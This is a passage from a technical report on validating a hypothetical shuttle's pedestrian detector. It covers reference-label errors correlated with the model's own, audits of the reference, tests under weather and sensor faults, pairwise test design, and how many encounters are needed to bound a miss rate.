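| How the mistakes overlap | Missed by both | Misses the test counts | Measured miss rate |
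|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | about 0.6 | 29.4 of 980 | 3.0% |
| Correlation of 0.6 | about 15 | 15 of 980 | 1.5% |
| All 20 shared | 20 | 10 of 980 | 1.0% |

Suppose the test data contain 1,000 people, of whom the model misses 30 and the reference omits 20. If these mistakes are independent, the model misses about 3% of the omitted people, the same as for everyone else, so omitting them barely changes the measured miss rate. If the model also misses all 20 omitted people, two-thirds of its failures disappear from the test. Even a reference that omitted 100 people at random would give the right miss rate, because the model would miss about 27 of the other 900, or 3%. For measuring misses, a mediocre reference whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's is therefore better than an accurate one that makes the same mistakes as the model. The mediocre reference is worse for measuring false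 alarms, because the test counts a false alarm whenever the model correctly detects a person the reference omits.

The correlation of 0.6 comes from an experiment. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained networks of different designs on separate data to classify small images. The networks' errors still had a correlation of about 0.6, where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 that they coincide exactly. If the model misses a share *p*₁ of pedestrians, the reference omits a share *p*₂, and the correlation is *ρ*, the share missed by both is

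*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With 3%, 2% and a correlation of 0.6, this gives about 1.5%, or 15 people in 1,000. Finding pedestrians is much harder than classifying small images, so the shuttle's correlation could be quite different, but its makers have no good reason to assume it is zero.

Similar models tend to share more mistakes. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared seven detectors on images from a driving simulator. One of them, YOLOv8n, made errors on 19% of objects, counting both missed objects and false detections. YOLOv5n, from the same family, was wrong on the same object as YOLOv8n in 16% of cases, compared with 8% for FCOS, which has a different design.

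### What each source can provide

The shuttle's makers can choose from five main sources of reference truth.

| Source | Cost | Accuracy | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| People labelling recordings | Minutes of work per object | Good for large, clear figures | Small or hidden figures, darkness, fog |
| Surveyed targets and satellite positioning | Staff and equipment for every encounter | A few centimetres in the open | Receivers near buildings, trees or tunnels; passers-by, who carry no receiver |
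| A second type of sensor | Hardware, then little per kilometre | Depends on distance and weather | Weather or obstacles that affect both sensors |
| Simulation | Very little per image | Exact for the simulated scene | Wherever simulated images differ from real ones |
| Labels from a larger model | Computing time | Varies widely between scenes | Crowds, and scenes that confuse both models |

Human labels are the usual choice, and good ones are expensive. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) timed several ways of labelling pedestrians in KITTI, a collection of street images. In the quickest, one person drew each box and 11 others judged whether it contained a pedestrian, which took about 82 seconds of work per box in total. The most thorough took almost four minutes. Saving money on labels can make a dataset worse, because using low-quality labels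 to correct one introduced more errors than it removed.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2026) measured how much the labels in four public datasets leave out. At least 11 people judged each object when the images were relabelled, and experts then searched for anything still missing. The experts checked 600 random images from each dataset except Cityscapes, where they checked all 500 validation images.

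| Dataset | Objects missing from original labels | Objects missing from new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (streets) | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| KITTI (streets) | 41.5% | 11.6% |

KITTI's figure is so high partly because its makers marked some regions as "don't care" and left the objects there unlabelled, while the experts counted everything visible. But the 2025 study excluded those regions, pedestrians who appeared very small, and doubtful cases, and still found that the original labels had omitted or misplaced at least 18% of pedestrians. The shuttle's detector may miss no more than 4.75% of pedestrians per image, so labels with that many mistakes cannot be used to check whether it meets the limit.

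A label's position can matter as well as its existence. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a detector's box may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. If the shuttle's camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a person 0.5 m wide is about 33 pixels wide at 30 m, so the box can be at most 3 pixels too wide. A labeller who draws the box 2 pixels too wide on each side exceeds that limit.

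With surveyed targets, the record doesn't depend on recognising anyone. Testers place a mannequin at a known position, so fog and darkness don't affect the record. Moving actors can carry a satellite receiver, but the 2021 review warns that wearing one as a backpack changes how they look to other sensors. The receiver's clock must also agree with the shuttle's. At 10 m/s, a difference of 0.1 s shifts the recorded distance by a metre.

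A simulator can supply labels automatically, as CARLA did for Nagao and Machida. Testers still need a rule for people the simulator includes but the camera cannot see, such as someone behind a wall. Even with correct labels, simulated scenes may not make good tests.

Automatic labels for real images are less dependable. *IndoorCrowd* (2026) compared three automatic methods of labelling people with human labels on 620 images. SAM3, a large general-purpose model, found 88–98% of the people, depending on the scene. But in the most crowded scene it marked 3,596 people where human labellers had marked 2,128, and only 52% of its detections were correct. The other two methods produced fewer false detections but found as few as 47% of the people in some scenes.

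Automatic labels can also be better than human ones. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) shows a daytime driving scene that one model labelled more accurately than people did. Automatic labels are often good enough for training, where a model can average out some of the mistakes. In *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026), all four detectors trained on automatic labels agreed with human labels better than the automatic labels themselves did. Testing against the automatic labels would have counted some of these improvements as errors, but the researchers labelled 86 test images by hand instead.

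### How the reference comes to share the model's mistakes

People label images faster when they correct a model's suggestions than when they start from an empty image, but the suggestions influence what they correct. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to correct a detector's boxes on driving images. Without guidance, they mostly adjusted boxes that were already accurate and left the ones with the most uncertain positions largely untouched. A second group saw the uncertain edges in red and concentrated on those boxes. This raised the average overlap with the correct boxes only from 88.3% to 89.0%, so colouring the edges helps but does not make the labels independent of the model's suggestions.

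The same study shows why testers should not assume that the reference is more accurate than the model. KITTI's original boxes had an average overlap of 84.7% with the corrected ones, while the detector's uncorrected boxes reached 86.9%. A test against the original labels would sometimes have penalised the detector where its boxes were more accurate than the labels.

Suggestions also affect how people classify objects. Penquitt and colleagues found in 2026 that suggesting a class made people more likely to choose it, by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO and 6.1 for objects in Cityscapes. They found no such effect in KITTI. A team therefore has to measure the bias on its own images by having people label some of them without suggestions.

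Frequent corrections are not evidence that labellers are thinking independently. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people labelling video accepted only 24.2% of a model's suggested segments unchanged, but they did not delete any. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people checking data tables had a weak tendency to under-report errors, which saved work, and that those who liked AI less were more accurate.

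Some researchers have used corrected suggestions to evaluate the system that made them. *LabelAny3D* (2026) presents both an automatic labelling method and a benchmark of 5,373 labels, which people made by reviewing the method's output. They accepted 3,146 of the labels without changes. The method then scored higher than a rival on this benchmark. It may well be better, but the comparison favoured it because more than half of the labels were its unchanged output.

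The worst case is a person the model misses, because the annotator then sees nothing to correct. In 2025, Penquitt and colleagues used detectors to look for mistakes in KITTI's pedestrian labels. Under the least restrictive settings, the detectors missed up to 66% of the mistakes, mainly because they had never proposed a box there.

A model can also learn the reference's mistakes during training. A YOLOv8-L detector trained on KITTI-style labels had an average precision of 74.7% when scored against KITTI's original labels, but only 26.7% against the new, more complete ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector not adapted to KITTI, improved from 29.2% to 39.4% and rose from fourth of six detectors to first. Some of this change reflects KITTI's convention of leaving certain regions unlabelled, but a detector that learned to ignore people in those regions would still be dangerous on a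 road.

Even labellers who never see a model's output will share its mistakes if they work from the same poor image. Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues (2024), in *MUSES*, measured this effect with 2,500 driving images, most of them taken in bad weather or darkness. Annotators first labelled each image on its own, then revised the labels using data from other sensors, neighbouring video frames and pictures of the same place in clear daylight. The revised labels contained about 1.5 times as many objects, and the same camera-based model's score for identifying and separating objects in the same images fell from 58.0% to 46.9%. The earlier score was higher because the first labels left out things that neither the annotators nor the model could make out.

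This work took an average of 4.6 hours per image, and 21.5% of the pixels still had no valid label. It is better to record these areas as unknown than as empty. A picture taken on a clear day can show a signpost that was hidden by fog, but not a pedestrian who has since left.

Fog also degrades other sensors. In the foggy MUSES scenes, 43.4% of the labelled objects reflected fewer than ten lidar pulses back to the sensor, and 22.3% reflected none. A lidar reference on the shuttle would therefore miss people in some of the same conditions as the camera, and it could not detect someone behind the same parked van. The 2021 review points out that automated vehicles often already use the best available sensors, so there may be nothing better to add as a reference. A drone can view the area behind the van from above, although trees and bridges can block its view.

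Moving the reference closer to the pedestrian helps more in fog. When visibility is 100 m, the shuttle's camera receives 41% of the original contrast of a person 30 m away. A fixed camera 5 m from the crossing would receive 86% (0.05^(5/100)). The fixed camera could therefore show people who are barely visible in the shuttle's images, even though it is the same type of sensor.

### Checks that need no labels

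Testers can look for some errors without a reference, by checking whether answers that ought to match really do.

- **Agreement between sensors:** the camera, lidar and radar should report the same pedestrian. If two of them report someone and the camera does not, the camera has probably missed a person. The 2021 review suggests that such votes could cover billions of kilometres with little human work, but it found no published use of them on real vehicle data.
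- **Consistency over time:** a pedestrian should not vanish for a quarter of a second. If the shuttle's detector reports someone in the first, second and fourth images but not the third, the third is probably a miss.
- **Unchanged output:** a change that leaves the pedestrian recognisable should leave the answer alone, as in the prediction-preservation requirement of Hu and colleagues. If testers reflect an image from left to right, the detections should move to the opposite side and otherwise stay the same.

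When two answers to the same question differ, at least one is wrong, so testers can use disagreements to calculate a minimum error rate. If two detectors disagree about 4% of pedestrians, their error rates must add up to at least 4%, so the worse detector is wrong about at least 2%. The disagreement does not show which detector is worse. *Differences in Detection* (Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher, 2026) compared a detector's results before and after random speckle was added to the images. As expected, the detector missed many objects it had found before, but it also found some it had missed in the clean images, so the original answer was not always the better one.

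Agreement gives no corresponding maximum, because both answers can be wrong. Two copies of the detector that always reports an empty road would pass all three checks. Real systems have less extreme versions of this problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reviewed a random sample of claims on which language models agreed and found that 5–18% were false. A monitor that shares a detector's weaknesses can fail in the same way during operation.

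These checks are therefore an easy way to find images worth reviewing. They cannot replace the reference, and neither can a review of only the images they flag. If every system misses a pedestrian, the systems will not disagree about that pedestrian, so the checks will not reveal the error.

### Auditing the reference

To find out how many people the reference omits, the shuttle's makers can check a random sample of its work by another method.

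1. Choose a method that does not use the shuttle's camera, its model or any suggested labels. The fixed camera at the crossing would do, with people labelling its images from scratch.
2. Within each combination of conditions, sort the images by whether the model and the reference reported someone. Draw a random sample from every group, including the images in which neither did. The images should be far enough apart in time that the same person doesn't appear repeatedly.
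3. Hide both sets of results from the auditors, and let them answer "cannot tell".
4. Scale the findings up to the size of each group, and calculate the error of the reference and the corrected miss rate of the model.

Suppose that the makers collect 10,000 images at dusk in haze, with no more than one pedestrian in each. The audit produces these illustrative results:

| Who reported a pedestrian | Images | Images audited | Pedestrians found | Estimated total |
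|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and reference | 960 | 96 | 96 | 960 |
| Reference only | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Model only | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Neither | 8,900 | 890 | 4 | 40 |

The reference lists 1,000 pedestrians, and the model missed 40 of them, or 4%, which would satisfy the limit of 4.75%. The audit raises the estimated number of pedestrians to 1,060, of whom the reference omitted 60, or 5.7%. The model missed 80 of the 1,060, so its corrected miss rate is about 7.5%, which exceeds the limit, and it fails.

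Half of the model's estimated misses come from the images in which neither system reported anyone. Auditing only the disagreements would have found none of these misses, and the miss rate would have appeared to be 40 / 1,020, or 3.9%. The auditors found only four people in this group of images, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 13%. Auditing more of these images would narrow the range.

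The makers have to repeat the calculation for each combination of conditions, because a reference that omits 1% of pedestrians in clear daylight might omit 20% in haze at night. If they used the daylight figure everywhere, they would overstate the detector's performance most in the conditions where the reference omits the most pedestrians.

The auditors will miss people too. To measure how many, the makers can send actors carrying satellite receivers through some of the audited scenes without telling the auditors. If the auditors find 99 of 100 actors at dusk but only 70 of 100 on a hazy night, the audit is not good enough for hazy nights. The makers would then have to rely on staged encounters in those conditions, using mannequins whose positions they know.

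## Producing tests across lighting, weather and sensor states

The makers of the hypothetical shuttle have a table of 24 combinations of conditions and a way to check who was really in the street. They still need test scenes for those combinations, and the weather they need won't occur on schedule. They can wait for the right conditions on the route, create them on a track or in a weather chamber, alter recorded images, or simulate the whole scene.

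| Method | What testers control | What is realistic | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting on the route | Time and place | Everything, including how people behave in rain | Confirm the combination with instruments |
| Track or chamber | Fog, rain, light and the mannequin's position | The camera and the mannequin, but only partly the weather | Measure drop sizes and visibility, and repeat some tests in natural weather |
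| Altered images | The kind and strength of the change | The original scene | Compare the detector's errors with those in real bad weather |
| Simulation | Everything in the scene | Only what the simulator models | Recreate real scenes and compare the errors |

### Real weather and artificial weather

Tests in real weather can reveal effects that nobody thought to imitate. In *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026) used a camera mounted outside a car to record a pedestrian for 100 seconds in each of three conditions. A small, older detector found the pedestrian in 100% of the images without rain, 8.3% in rain, and 41.6% in rain when a jet of air blew drops off the lens. Clearing the lens recovered about 33 of the 92 percentage points lost. Rain in the air, dim light and drops that the jet missed could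 all have contributed to the remaining loss. The experiment is too small to give a miss rate for rain in general, because 100 seconds of one scene is closer to a single encounter than to hundreds of independent ones.

Images of real fog are harder to collect. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, had 270,000 clear-weather images for training but only 1,140 of real fog. They note that fewer people and vehicles are out in fog, so each image also contains fewer objects to detect.

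In a fog chamber, testers can put the same mannequin in the same place with and without fog. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes a chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, France, that is 30 m long, 5.5 m wide and 2 m high. It produces fog with a mean droplet diameter of 2 or 6 micrometres. According to *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), an instrument there records visibility every second. The tests in *LIBRE* (2020) took place in a longer facility in Japan, with fog along a 200 m track, rain along half of it, and a movable 6-kilowatt lamp to imitate the sun. The fog took about ten minutes to regain its full density between experiments.

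These facilities often produce worse weather than the shuttle is meant to handle. *LIBRE* used fog with a visibility of 10 to 80 m. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) used rain of 16 and 98 mm/h in a German test hall. The shuttle's ODD covers visibility down to 100 m and rain up to 10 mm/h, so these settings are all outside it, and a failure in them wouldn't refute the makers' claim.

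Testers can partly work around this for fog, because the loss of contrast depends on distance divided by visibility. A mannequin 10 m away when visibility is 33 m loses as much contrast as one 30 m away when visibility is 100 m. But the closer mannequin would look three times as large, so testers would need one a third of the normal size.

Artificial rain also differs from natural rain. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* treats this difference as less important than repeatable conditions. That priority makes sense when comparing two sensors, but not when estimating how many people a shuttle will fail to detect in November. The lidars in *LIBRE* detected "rain pillars", which suggests that the spray was less even than natural rain. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025), which used sprinklers on an outdoor track, makes such differences easier to check because it includes measurements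 of rain intensity, drop size, wind and visibility.

### Adding weather to recorded images

Altering a recorded image keeps the street, the people and the labels the same, so any change in the detector's output must come from the alteration. Mohamed and Huang's software adds fog by estimating the distance to everything in the image. It then fades each part according to its distance and a chosen visibility, and uses the same visibility to weaken and scatter the lidar's returns.

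The researchers asked 22 people to compare fog images from the new method with images from an older one. In 440 judgements, they chose the new fog as more realistic 92.95% of the time. The added realism made no measurable difference to detection. When the researchers trained detectors first on artificial fog and then on real fog, the average score on real fog was 0.272 with the new method and 0.279 with the old one. This gap is well within the variation between training runs.

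In the same paper, detectors trained on artificial fog did better in artificial fog than detectors trained only in clear weather. In real fog, the clear-weather detectors scored 0.065 and the two kinds of fog-trained detector scored 0.063 and 0.059. These scores are all very low, and the real images came from a different part of the world, so the small gap is weak evidence of which training is better. But a team that tested only in artificial fog would have reported an improvement that didn't carry over to real fog.

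Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, asked whether models that cope well with artificial changes to images also cope well with real conditions. They tested models that label every pixel of a street scene on a standard set of 15 artificial changes and on real images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's score in one test perfectly predicts its score in the other.

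| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that artificial changes are a reliable substitute for collecting real images. This may be true for choosing between models, but correlation isn't enough to support a claim about reliability because it doesn't measure the size of the errors. If three models missed 2%, 3% and 4% of pedestrians in artificial fog and 20%, 30% and 40% in real fog, the correlation would be perfect.

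*Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues, 2026) compared how much artificial and real rain lower the scores of pixel-labelling models. One older method of adding rain lowered scores well below their level in real rain, while two others left them close to their clear-weather level, so a test could be too harsh or too lenient depending on the method used. The paper's own method adds reflections, puddles, fog and streaks in turn. One model's scores on the resulting images largely overlapped with its scores in real rain, but two other models did worse on the artificial images. Adding reflections on the wet road lowered scores more than adding puddles did, so a test that adds only streaks leaves out an important effect of rain.

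Tijink and colleagues developed the method for daylight images, and it doesn't add drops to the lens. Such drops had a large effect in the outdoor test by Sabry and colleagues. So the shuttle's makers couldn't use the method on its own to test heavy rain at night.

The makers could check artificial haze by photographing mannequins on the same street in clear air and in real haze, then adding artificial haze of the same measured visibility to the clear pictures. Suppose the detector misses 2% of the mannequins in clear air, 4% in artificial haze and 10% in real haze. The artificial haze has reproduced only 2 of the 8 percentage points that real haze adds, so the makers shouldn't use it to estimate the miss rate. They should also check whether the detector misses the same mannequins in both kinds of haze.

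### Simulated scenes and the runway dataset

A simulator can show the same scene in any weather. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) pairs simulated drone scenes in bad weather with identical scenes in clear weather. Averaged over several detectors, every kind of bad weather lowered the scores, mainly because the detectors missed more drones. They didn't start reporting drones that weren't there. Because the scenes in each pair differ only in weather, the lower scores can be attributed to how the weather looks in the simulator, which may differ from how real weather looks.

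The runway dataset described by Cappi and colleagues is an example of turning written conditions into a set of images. Once they had translated the approach cone into positions in the image, experts listed what a person needs to recognise a runway, such as its four-sided outline and main markings, and what should not matter, such as the colour of the surrounding fields. A model that relied on green fields might fail in winter, so the dataset needs varied surroundings.

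The team sampled random positions within the cone and used Google Earth Studio to render the view from each. Software calculated the labels by projecting the runway's known corners into each image. The team then considered four requirements for the data.

| Requirement | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Source suitability | The generated images are close enough to what a real camera would record | Left for future work |
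| Completeness | The images cover the stated conditions | Training positions fill the cone, and the airports are spread around the world |
| Representativeness | Each feature has the specified distribution | Runway shapes and sizes are similar in training and test images, but few runways fill much of the picture |
| Accuracy | The labels are correct | Automatic projection places the corners precisely |

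Too few images show the runway looking large, so more are needed from the aircraft's last moments before landing. Cappi and colleagues compared the training images with test images that they assumed faithfully represented the ODD. This check might miss some gaps, because two sets from the same generator can resemble each other while both differ from real landings. In real footage, for example, runways tended to appear towards the bottom right of the picture, apparently because of where the cameras sat in the cockpit.

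The team restricted the ODD to clear daylight because the generator, Google Earth Studio, couldn't produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. This restriction didn't depend on any detector's results, so it isn't circular. But aircraft also land at night, and a test tool's limits are a poor reason to exclude night from a finished system's domain.

Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, extended the dataset to five image generators and 260 airports. They used about half of the airports for training and reserved the rest for testing, so that a detector couldn't succeed by remembering a particular runway. A detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four generators, so testing it only in X-Plane would have greatly overestimated its performance. The detector trained on all five sources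 did best on average, although agreement among five generators doesn't establish that they match a real camera. Two of the generators can simulate bad weather, but the dataset includes only good weather.

Altering images can also correct gaps in coverage. In the drone project, *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*, 70% of the objects were near the centre of the picture, although the ODD required them to be spread evenly. To move the drones around the frame, the team added background around each image and cropped it at random positions. It then divided the data into training, validation and test sets. Unless the team kept all versions of an original image in the same set, the detector may have trained on near-copies of its test images.

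### When the sensors are at fault

Dirt, blur and misalignment can make a detector miss objects even in perfect weather. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) added such faults to recordings from a car with six cameras and a lidar. The table gives the results for BEVFusion, an established detector that combines camera and lidar data. Without any fault, it scored 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects both finding objects and placing them correctly.

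| Fault | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing lidar beams | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Fog in the camera images only | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Motion blur | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Sensors misaligned in space | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Sensors out of step in time | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

The detector's score was 0.54 without camera images and 0.11 without lidar. Essl and colleagues trained a modified version on examples with one sensor missing. Its score without cameras rose to 0.70, the same as with both sensors, but it scored only 0.32 with severe loss of lidar beams. A detector that copes with a missing sensor may still perform poorly with a faulty one, so testers need to test both conditions.

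The fog result is probably too favourable, because real fog would also degrade the lidar. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) uses a more realistic procedure, in which fog, rain and snow affect both sensors and darkness affects only the camera.

The spacing between test levels also matters. In *MSC-Bench*, Hao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors in artificial fog with visibilities of 300, 150 and 50 m. Performance was stable at 300 and 150 m but fell sharply at 50 m. The shuttle's limit of 100 m lies between the last two levels, so its makers would need tests close to that limit to find out whether performance starts to fall above or below it. The detector with the best score on clean data wasn't the most robust, so a good-weather ranking is a poor guide to performance in bad weather.

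A description of a fault also has to identify the faulty sensor. Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp (2026), in *FlowCalib*, turned the lidar 3° to one side in one test and the camera 3° to the other side in another. The misalignment between the two sensors was identical, but the four detectors lost much more accuracy when the lidar was turned. If the shuttle's camera turned by 3°, a person 30 m away would appear about 1.6 m to one side of their true position, so someone in the shuttle's path could appear to be on the pavement.

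Many benchmarks describe faults by levels such as "severity 3", which can't be compared with an instrument reading. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a tool for testing camera-based navigation, sets rain in mm/h and calculates motion blur from the vehicle's speed and the camera's exposure time. Dirt is simpler to test without software. The shuttle's makers can smear dirt on the lens cover until about 10% is covered, measure the coverage against the lit panel, and then drive the shuttle.

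### Six tests instead of 24

Hao and colleagues found that losing some camera views or some lidar returns had little effect on the detectors, but losing both at once lowered their performance substantially. Testing each condition on its own is therefore not enough, but testing every combination may require too many tests.

Software testers often compromise by covering every pair. For the shuttle, this means that each band of light must occur with each band of visibility, rain and lens cleanliness, and likewise for every other two variables. There are 30 such pairs, and six tests cover them all:

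| Test | Light | Visibility | Rain | Lens | Combination in the earlier table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Daylight | Clear | Light | Clean | 1 |
| B | Daylight | Hazy | Heavy | Dirty | 8 |
| C | Dusk | Clear | Heavy | Clean | 11 |
| D | Dusk | Hazy | Light | Dirty | 14 |
| E | Night | Clear | Light | Dirty | 18 |
| F | Night | Hazy | Heavy | Clean | 23 |

At least six tests are needed, because three bands of light and two of visibility make six pairs, and each test can cover only one of these pairs. A "test" here means a whole set of encounters, and the number of encounters it needs is calculated separately.

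The six tests can miss a fault that occurs only when three conditions coincide. Suppose the detector works under any one or two of dusk, heavy rain and a dirty lens, but fails under all three. Test C has dusk and heavy rain, D has dusk and a dirty lens, and B has heavy rain and a dirty lens. The detector passes all three tests, although it will fail in combinations 12 and 16. The six tests cover only 24 of the 44 possible sets of three bands. Covering all 44 takes 12 tests, and those could still miss a fault that occurs only when four conditions coincide.

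Knowledge of the camera can help the makers choose the extra tests. Dirt holds water on a lens, and dim light leaves less contrast to lose, so they have good reason to add combinations 12, 16, 20 and 24, in which heavy rain and a dirty lens coincide at dusk or at night. That brings the total to ten.

It is also hard to tell from the six tests why the detector failed. If it does badly in B, the cause could be haze, rain, dirt or some combination, and the makers would have to change one condition at a time to find out. The average of the six results also doesn't give a miss rate for the route, because daylight with a clean lens may be a hundred times more common there than haze and heavy rain at night.

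### Keeping the tests independent of the detector

Test makers should choose the combinations of lighting, weather and sensor states, the number of encounters, and the rules for excluding recordings before they score anything. For example, *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026), a study of software that realigns a camera with a lidar, specified in advance which recordings would serve each purpose and used no final result to change the assignment.

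Some recordings will be unusable, and test makers need to log each one with its reason. Bougacha and colleagues planned roughly 30,000 images from each of their five generators but ended up with about 110,000 in total, about a quarter fewer than planned. They discarded, for example, views from inside a hillside and runways with badly distorted markings. People can identify these image faults without running a detector.

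A recording lost to a sensor failure can also count as a test result. Suppose the shuttle's makers stage 100 encounters in combination 12, and rain makes the camera restart during 20 of them. The detector misses 4 of the 80 people in the other encounters, or 5%. If the same restarts would leave the shuttle unable to detect people in service, the system as a whole missed 24 of 100. The makers may exclude an encounter because a tester forgot to switch on the recorder, but not because rain got into the camera.

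Hard scenes also belong in the test. If a pedestrian in a dark coat was in the street and within the range the detector has to cover, the scene stays in, even if the detector had little chance of finding them. Scoring rules can remove hard cases less visibly. Bougacha and colleagues propose a score that counts whichever selection of runways just outside the ODD gives the detector the best result. One detector scored 0.650 when all of these runways counted and 0.688 under the new rule. This is acceptable because the rule affects only runways outside the ODD and the researchers publish the ordinary scores alongside the new ones. Inside the ODD, the same rule would leave out misses that the test should count.

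Makers should also search deliberately for failures, since a few well-chosen scenes can reveal a weakness that thousands of random ones would miss. But the share of those scenes that the detector fails is not its miss rate. Suppose that people in dark coats on wet evenings make up 1% of encounters on the route, and that the detector misses 40% of them and 2% of everyone else. If a search concentrates on the weakness and spends 90% of its tests there, the two figures are:

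- in the search: 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 2% = 36.2%
- on the route: 0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 2% ≈ 2.4%

A search can also understate a detector's weaknesses. If it covers only fog, it may find no failures in a detector that misses people in dark coats. The makers should therefore use searches to find faults to repair, and measure how often the detector misses people on a separate set of scenes chosen without regard to its errors.

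## Counting test cases and reporting reliability for each condition

Suppose the makers of the hypothetical shuttle stage 50 encounters with a pedestrian at dusk in haze, and the detector detects the pedestrian every time. A detector that misses 5% of people would do equally well about one time in 13 (0.95^50 ≈ 0.077), so the result is weak evidence of a low miss rate. How many encounters they need depends on the upper limit on the miss rate they want to show and on what they count as a separate trial.

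An encounter here is one approach to one pedestrian. The shuttle misses a pedestrian if it has not confirmed them by the time they are 17.5 m away. The safety analysis allows misses in 0.1% of encounters, but the makers start with a looser, illustrative limit of 1% for a trial period with a safety driver on board.

### From a limit to a number of encounters

If the true miss rate is 1%, the chance of no misses in *n* independent encounters is 0.99^*n*. It first falls below 5% at 299 encounters:

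- 0.99^298 ≈ 0.05004
- 0.99^299 ≈ 0.04954

After 299 encounters without a miss, the makers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. The 95% describes the test, in that a detector with a miss rate of 1% or more would pass it at most 5% of the time. For any limit, *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* gives the minimum as

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − limit)

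which is roughly 3 divided by the limit, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

If the makers want to allow one miss, they have to add the chance of exactly one miss to the chance of none:

0.99^*n* + *n* × 0.01 × 0.99^(*n* − 1) < 0.05

This takes 473 encounters. Allowing two misses takes 628, and allowing three takes 773.

If there are no misses, testing all 24 combinations takes 24 × 299 = 7,176 encounters. The stricter limit of 0.1% would take 2,995 per combination, or 71,880 in all.

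These totals are minimums, and a good detector will often fail such a short test. One that misses 0.5% of people, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 encounters without a miss. Even a detector that misses 0.1% has less than one chance in 1,000 of completing all 7,176 without a miss. Wiesbrock gives a formula for a fairer test. By that formula, the makers need about 2,580 encounters per combination if they want a detector with a 0.5% miss rate to pass 90% of the time and one with a 1% miss rate to pass only 5% of the time.

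They also have to choose the number of encounters in advance. Suppose they plan 299 encounters, see one miss, and continue to 473. A detector with a true miss rate of exactly 1% then has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. To avoid this, the makers could commit to 473 encounters from the start or use confidence limits that stay valid whenever testing stops, as *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) does for software. These limits require somewhat more tests.

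The encounters also have to differ from one another. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* points out that a trained model that no longer learns always produces the same output for the same input. So the randomness in these calculations comes from which pedestrians the shuttle meets. Showing it the same mannequin in the same place 299 times would mostly repeat one trial.

### Why frames are not separate trials

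The distance to a pedestrian falls from 30 m to 17.5 m in 1.25 s, and a camera running at 24 frames a second takes 30 pictures in that time. A team that films 240 pedestrians has 7,200 frames. Successive frames of the same person are not independent, so detecting the person in all 7,200 is weaker evidence than 7,200 independent successes would be. The team therefore can't use the rule of three, which assumes independence, to put the miss rate below 3 / 7,200, or about 0.04%.

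Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to tests of language models. With *m* frames per pedestrian and a correlation *ρ* between the results of frames from the same encounter, it is

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

With 30 frames per person and an illustrative correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.8 = 24.2. The 7,200 frames therefore count as 7,200 / 24.2 ≈ 298 independent frames, and the limit on the miss rate per frame rises from 0.04% to about 1%. The team has only 240 trials, one for each person, to estimate the share of pedestrians the shuttle fails to confirm.

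The design effect is an approximation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends a beta-binomial model for careful work. For the shuttle, this model would give each pedestrian their own probability of being missed in any given frame. The team needs other data to estimate the correlation, because they cannot tell from a test without misses whether misses tend to cluster.

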